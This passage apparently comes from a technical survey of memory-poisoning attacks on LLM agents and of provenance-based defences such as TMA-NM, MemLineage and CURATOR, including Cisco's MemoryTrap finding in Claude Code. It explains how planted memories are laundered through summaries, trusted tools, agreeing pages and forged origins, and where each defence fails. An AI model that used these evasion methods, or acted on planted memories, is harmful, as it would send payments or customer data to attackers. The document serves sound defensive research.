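A small demonstration with a coding assistant showed the same pattern. A false web report that a project had switched databases misled a simpler memory that retrieved all statements, but not Nous. However, Nous answered wrongly when a true correction came through a distrusted channel, while the simpler memory answered correctly.

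### The cost of filtering sources elsewhere

Two studies with other systems found very different side effects. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested agents whose memories record who has permission to do what. Filtering those records by source cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. This was partly because the filter deleted valid permissions if the record also cited a colleague. In finance, only 28% of legitimate actions remained.

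*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that blocking user-generated sites, such as forums, barely lowered the quality scores of reports from Co-STORM, a program that writes reports from web searches. These sites had supplied about 2 of the 12.5 pages used per report. The average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although a language model did the scoring, and it rated qualities such as coverage and depth.

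The difference probably depends on whether the information exists elsewhere. A research program can often find the same fact on another site, while a permission may appear in only one record. The shop's assistant could ignore every outside page about its own return policy and lose nothing, but outside pages might be its only source for a manufacturer's recall.

### A provenance term on small devices

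Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, added a provenance penalty to a memory system called CURATOR, which they designed for robots and other devices with little storage. It scores each memory by its value per byte:

score = (value − λ × harm) / size

Part of the harm term is a provenance risk, which depends on where the memory came from, how often it has been reinforced and whether it resembles an injected instruction. The constant λ sets how heavily harm counts in the score. The system keeps, shares and accepts memories according to this score.

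In a test on real hardware, two small computers with robot arms received memories from a third over a wireless link. With a 3-billion-parameter model, planted memories succeeded 64% of the time without the provenance check and 3% with it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 62% to 3%. Task quality was slightly higher with the check than without it, unlike in Aegis, where it dropped sharply.

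In a separate benchmark, attacks with four planted memories succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended system, and the provenance check cut that rate to zero. When the attacker forged the memories' origin, disguising them as the agent's own experience, the rate rose again, reaching 30% with fifteen planted memories.

These results don't show what the channel contributes on its own. An honest memory from another device has the same outside origin as a planted one. According to Wu and colleagues, CURATOR accepts the honest memory because it has little self-reinforcement and doesn't resemble an instruction. A plain false statement could have both properties, so CURATOR might accept it, as Aegis's screening did.

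The paper is also inconsistent about repetition. Its introduction describes a suspect memory as one that nothing has reinforced, while the evaluation treats low reinforcement as a sign of honesty. So it's unclear whether repeating a planted memory would help the attacker or expose the attack.

### Trust levels set by the researchers

In all three studies, the researchers tested their own systems and chose the trust levels or weights by hand. Singh assumes an oracle that assigns every channel the right score, and tests only on artificial facts and a single code repository. Wu and colleagues fixed the weights of their provenance check in advance. Karunanidhi tested Aegis with one embedding model and one answering model, against an attacker who never adjusted the false memories after seeing what Aegis retrieved.

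Trust scores can also look better than they are in an experiment where only attackers use the distrusted sources. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that source identity alone fully revealed which documents were planted in their own tests, so they don't count their per-source trust score as evidence of detection. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that 12 didn't report how often the defence rejected honest documents at the setting used.

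Karunanidhi's first experiment had the same flaw, and the four additional runs that corrected it cost $11.22.

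## Authority to act bound to the channel of origin: the TMA-NM proposal

Karunanidhi's experiments suggest that a trust weight strong enough to keep false memories out of the prompt also keeps out true ones from the same channel. An assistant can avoid this trade-off if it may read untrusted text but not act on it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, by Yedidel Louck of Ariel University, builds on this idea with a defence called TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). TMA-NM controls whether a memory may lead to an action with consequences, such as a payment, a changed setting or an email containing customer data, without trying to determine whether the memory is true.

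The shop's assistant could still read an email that gives a supplier's new bank details and mention it to the owner, but that email alone wouldn't authorize the assistant to pay the new account.

### Three kinds of laundering

A system that restricts untrusted text has to recognise that text weeks later, after the agent has rewritten it or passed it through other software. Louck describes three kinds of laundering that make this difficult.

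An agent can disguise the origin of untrusted text by summarising it. Suppose a web page tells agents to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note, which looks like its own advice, and sends the list.

A trusted tool can do the same by repeating what it receives. The shop may have good reason to trust its document converter, but if the assistant converts a planted invoice, the output contains the planted account number.

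An attacker can also plant several items that agree with each other, such as the heater customer's four pages, to raise their scores in a system that treats agreement as evidence of reliability.

In all three cases the text gains trust although nobody trustworthy has checked it. Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's trust label in this way. If D(x) is the label that a defence gives to item x, and τ is any series of laundering steps, a non-malleable defence guarantees

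D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

### Labels that pass from inputs to outputs

TMA-NM adapts information-flow control, an old security technique that labels data by trust level and limits what data with each label may influence. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that Fides, an earlier system of this kind for AI agents, erases its labels at the end of each run. Text the agent saved to memory therefore has no label when a later run retrieves it.

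TMA-NM stores the label with the memory. Text from the user or a trusted tool may support actions, the agent's own notes may inform its answers, and outside text has no authority at all. When the agent makes something new from several inputs, the monitor applies one rule:

label of the new item = lowest label among its inputs

A summary of both the shop's policy page and a planted page is therefore untrusted, even if every sentence in it came from the policy page. The monitor applies the same rule to tools, without inspecting their internal workings. It marks a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all the inputs to that call were trusted.

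To resist planted agreement, TMA-NM ignores how many untrusted items contain a claim. An action based on untrusted content needs confirmation from at least two independent trusted parties, or fresh approval from the user. The approval covers one exact action, including the recipient and the amount, and the agent can't reuse it or change the details afterwards.

The monitor also logs every write and decision. Each log entry depends on a hash of the one before, so later tampering is visible. The log helps with investigations but doesn't block attacks, and removing it made no difference to the test results.

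### A payment to a new account

Suppose the shop owes a heater manufacturer £2,400, and an attacker has planted five pages that give a false account number for the manufacturer. Before the assistant pays, TMA-NM follows these steps:

1. Take the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. Look for untrusted memories that push the agent towards this value. If there are none, allow the payment.
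3. Count the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the payment.
4. Check whether the user has freshly approved this exact payment. If so, allow it and cancel the approval.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Step 2 finds the five planted pages, and step 3 finds nobody who confirms the number, so the assistant can't pay unless the owner approves. Five hundred planted pages would give the same result, because untrusted pages never count in step 3. A page that claims the bank has verified the account doesn't count either, because it is still untrusted.

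Suppose the manufacturer really has changed banks and announces it by email. This email is untrusted too, but the shop's supplier registry lists the new account and the bank independently confirms it. The registry and the bank count as two parties under Step 3, so the assistant pays without asking the owner. If only the registry confirmed the account number, the assistant would have to ask.

Read literally, the rule also lets an attacker cause trouble with true information. If the correct account number comes only from the registry, step 2 finds no untrusted memories and the payment goes through. But if the attacker plants a page with the same number, step 2 may find it, and the payment then needs a second trusted party or the owner's approval. The shop loses no money, but an owner who receives many needless requests may start approving them without reading them.

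### What the three theorems cover

Louck states three theorems:

- A rule that relies on a memory's content, or on derivation links that rewriting can remove, isn't safe against laundering.
- A safe system has to record the origin of a memory when it writes the memory.
- TMA-NM's rule is sufficient to stop untrusted memories from causing actions without two independent trusted parties or fresh user approval.

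A program called TLC checked these claims by exploring every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two trusted parties. With a content-based rule, TLC found that storing untrusted text, paraphrasing it, and then acting on it could break security. It also found a violation when Louck switched off the labelling of origins. With TMA-NM's full rule, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

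A real memory has far more than three slots, so Louck adds an inductive argument. TLC started from every state of the small model that satisfies the safety conditions, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks those conditions. Louck then goes through each kind of step by hand and explains why the number of slots or sessions doesn't matter. Paraphrasing, for example, changes only an item's text and links, and TMA-NM's rule doesn't depend on either. Louck leaves a fully machine-checked proof for memories of any size to future work.

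The theorem about content-based rules is too broad as worded, because a rule that refuses every action is safe against laundering. The argument supports the narrower claim that a content-based rule can't be both safe and useful when laundered text looks the same as honest text.

In the TMA-NM model, the condition for allowing an action is exactly the safety property that TLC checks, so the theorem mainly confirms that no other step bypasses the condition. The model also leaves out a hard practical problem. Its paraphrase step edits an existing item and keeps the item's origin, but a real agent writes a new note, and the monitor has to identify which inputs went into it.

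### Results with eight models

Louck tested five rules with eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action. The table shows percentages averaged over the models. The last column covers legitimate actions that rest on an untrusted source and have no confirmation.

| Rule | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed actions allowed without asking |
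|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Tracking of derivation | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The content-based score gave no protection against laundering, since 68% of attacks succeeded, the same rate as with no defence. TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts for each kind of laundering. With that many trials, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2%.

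The three rival defences are simple rules that Louck wrote to represent each approach, not the original systems. The content-based rule allows an action if any supporting memory looks harmless or if at least two memories give the same value, so one extra copy is enough to defeat it. The single-session rule assumes that nobody has tampered with the memory, although the test is about tampering.

Because the rules are fixed, the percentages mostly reflect how often the models attempted the attacker's action. Without a defence, they did so in 74% of summary attacks, 68% of tool attacks and 61% of planted-agreement attacks. Derivation tracking blocks only planted-agreement attacks, so its 47% in the table is the average of 74%, 68% and 0%.

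A more informative test used an adjustable content filter. A language model rated each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked it. At the strictest setting that still allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded. A stricter setting cut this to 3.7% but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. The test used three models and 108 episodes in total.

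Louck also recreated four published memory attacks. They succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 attempts with TMA-NM. In a separate test with Mem0, which rewrites entries before storing them, attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both cases. Mem0's rewriting couldn't remove the labels because the monitor kept its own record of them.

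The two-party rule mattered more for usefulness than for security. When Louck removed it, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, because legitimate outside information could no longer lead to action.

A system could instead show the model the labels and let it decide. According to AAIF's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain*, a warning that stored context came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The post calls this a large improvement but a terrible security boundary. TMA-NM makes its decision outside the model, so persuading the model to ignore a label doesn't change the outcome.

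### Wrong labels and dependent confirmations

All these guarantees require correct labels. Louck assumes that the monitor can verify each channel, for example through signed tool responses, and that an attacker can't forge an origin. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found would challenge these assumptions, because their hidden instructions arrive as the user's prompt and could get the highest label.

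The main remaining risk is a compromised trusted tool. If an attacker takes over the supplier registry, the false account number it returns is labeled as trusted. When an untrusted page has also suggested the number, the two-party rule limits the damage, because the registry supplies only one of the two confirmations. But if the number comes from the registry alone, step 2 finds nothing untrusted and the payment goes through without any confirmation.

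The rule also needs the two parties to be independent. Louck requires separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. The monitor records an administrative domain for each party and counts parties from the same domain as one. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with three models when the attacker controlled some of the trusted parties.

| Parties the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Success when the monitor only counts parties | Success when it also checks domains |
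|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two from the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The domain check works only if someone has recorded the domains correctly. Suppose a clerk copies the account number from a planted page into both the supplier registry and the accounting software. The two systems come from different companies, so the monitor may count them as independent, although both confirmations come from the attacker's page. TMA-NM doesn't detect such hidden dependence, which is also the unsolved part of counting evidence origins.

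Requiring more confirmations makes attacks harder but also makes the agent ask the user more often. Louck recommends two for routine actions that the user can reverse and at least three for large payments or password changes. It is still unclear how often an ordinary task has two independent trusted parties.

### False answers and the heater refund

TMA-NM doesn't stop the assistant from giving false answers when it takes no action based on them. The assistant could still wrongly tell a customer that the return period is 90 days, although the system would show where the claim came from. A customer who relied on that answer could miss the real deadline and lose money, even though the assistant took no action that the rule covers.

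Even the refund for the sixty-day-old heater might get past the rule. It goes to the right customer for the right amount, and both values come from the shop's own order record. The planted page affects only the assistant's decision to pay. The published steps check values such as a recipient or a setting, so they could find nothing untrusted in the payment and allow it. Louck's stated goal would forbid this refund because an untrusted memory caused it. To enforce that goal, the shop would have to treat the return period as a protected value and accept it only from its own policy.

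The monitor also has to identify which memory supplied a value. Some of Louck's tests did this by comparing text, which an attacker could defeat by disguising the value. The comparison could also fail if an agent pieced together an account number from several harmless-looking fragments. Attaching the label to the value and carrying it through every step would be more reliable. Louck leaves this to future work.

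### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage to track what each memory derives from. It signs every entry cryptographically and records which earlier entries the agent had in front of it when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust:

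level of new entry = highest level among earlier entries with w > τ

The threshold τ lets the system ignore weak influences, but it also lets an attacker launder planted text by having it rewritten repeatedly. In one test, the weight of each successive link fell from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ = 0.3, a planted page keeps its external label through four rounds of rewriting and loses it in the fifth, because MemLineage trusts any entry that has no link above the threshold. An attacker gets the same result if the agent saves a note without recording the planted page as a source.

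Ouyang and Hou reported these failures themselves and tested stricter settings that stopped each one. The setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries without recorded sources also blocked a harmless reminder that the user had saved directly.

Ouyang and Hou ran their main tests in MemLineage's simpler mode, which gives a weight of 1 to every entry retrieved just before a write. In this mode, a summary keeps its link to the planted page, so the summary attack that defeated Louck's derivation rule should fail, provided the system has recorded the retrieval. The 47% in Louck's results therefore doesn't measure how well MemLineage works in this mode.

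In this mode, MemLineage also resembles TMA-NM more closely than Louck's comparison suggests. TMA-NM needs a list of inputs before it can find the lowest label among them. The safest list includes everything the agent has read, but then every note the agent writes after opening one web page becomes untrusted. A shorter list keeps more notes usable but risks leaving out a page that influenced the note.

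Derivation tracking has more difficulty with trusted tools that repeat planted text. Louck tested a stricter version that refuses an action when a memory's origin is unclear. It reduced the success rate of summary attacks from 78% to zero, but 74% of tool attacks still succeeded because the tool's output had a real link to a trusted source. It also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

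MemLineage can ask the user whether to act on untrusted information, so Louck isn't quite right that it offers no way for such information to lead to action when it is legitimate. MemLineage can also repair an action. If a planted page supplies the wrong account number and a trusted bill has the right one, it can replace the number and make the payment. In 13 test actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information, this approach blocked every value supplied by the attacker and still completed nine of the actions, while a rule that refused whenever untrusted text was present completed none.

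The evidence for MemLineage with live models is thin. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a planted document triggered the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In a benchmark of banking tasks, only one of six attacks succeeded without a defence. When the researchers made the agent trust instructions in tool outputs, all six succeeded without a defence and none with MemLineage.

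### OWASP's guidance and the MemoryTrap case

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, worked with more than 100 experts and practitioners to list the ten main risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). The list includes memory and context poisoning, under the code ASI06. Singh notes that OWASP already recommends tracking provenance, and adds that a provenance score offers little protection if untrusted content can lose its label when it passes through a trusted intermediary. Singh's own system, Nous, doesn't track labels through such intermediaries.

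OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by the co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes MemoryTrap, an ASI06 attack that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. A developer downloads a project, Claude Code detects missing software packages, and the developer approves their installation. The malicious content then spreads to the assistant's memory, global settings and system prompt, where it can influence later sessions in other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

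The developer approved an installation, not a change to the assistant's memory. TMA-NM's single-use approvals would keep those decisions separate, but only if every change to memory passes through the monitor. Software running on the developer's computer may be able to edit the memory files directly. MemLineage's signatures would expose such an edit unless the software could also obtain the signing keys.

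OWASP also has a reference implementation for ASI06 that checks everything an agent reads from or writes to memory. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it compares protected entries with stored hashes to detect tampering and looks for signs of injected instructions. But like the screening in Aegis, this search for instructions would miss a plain false statement, such as a wrong account number.
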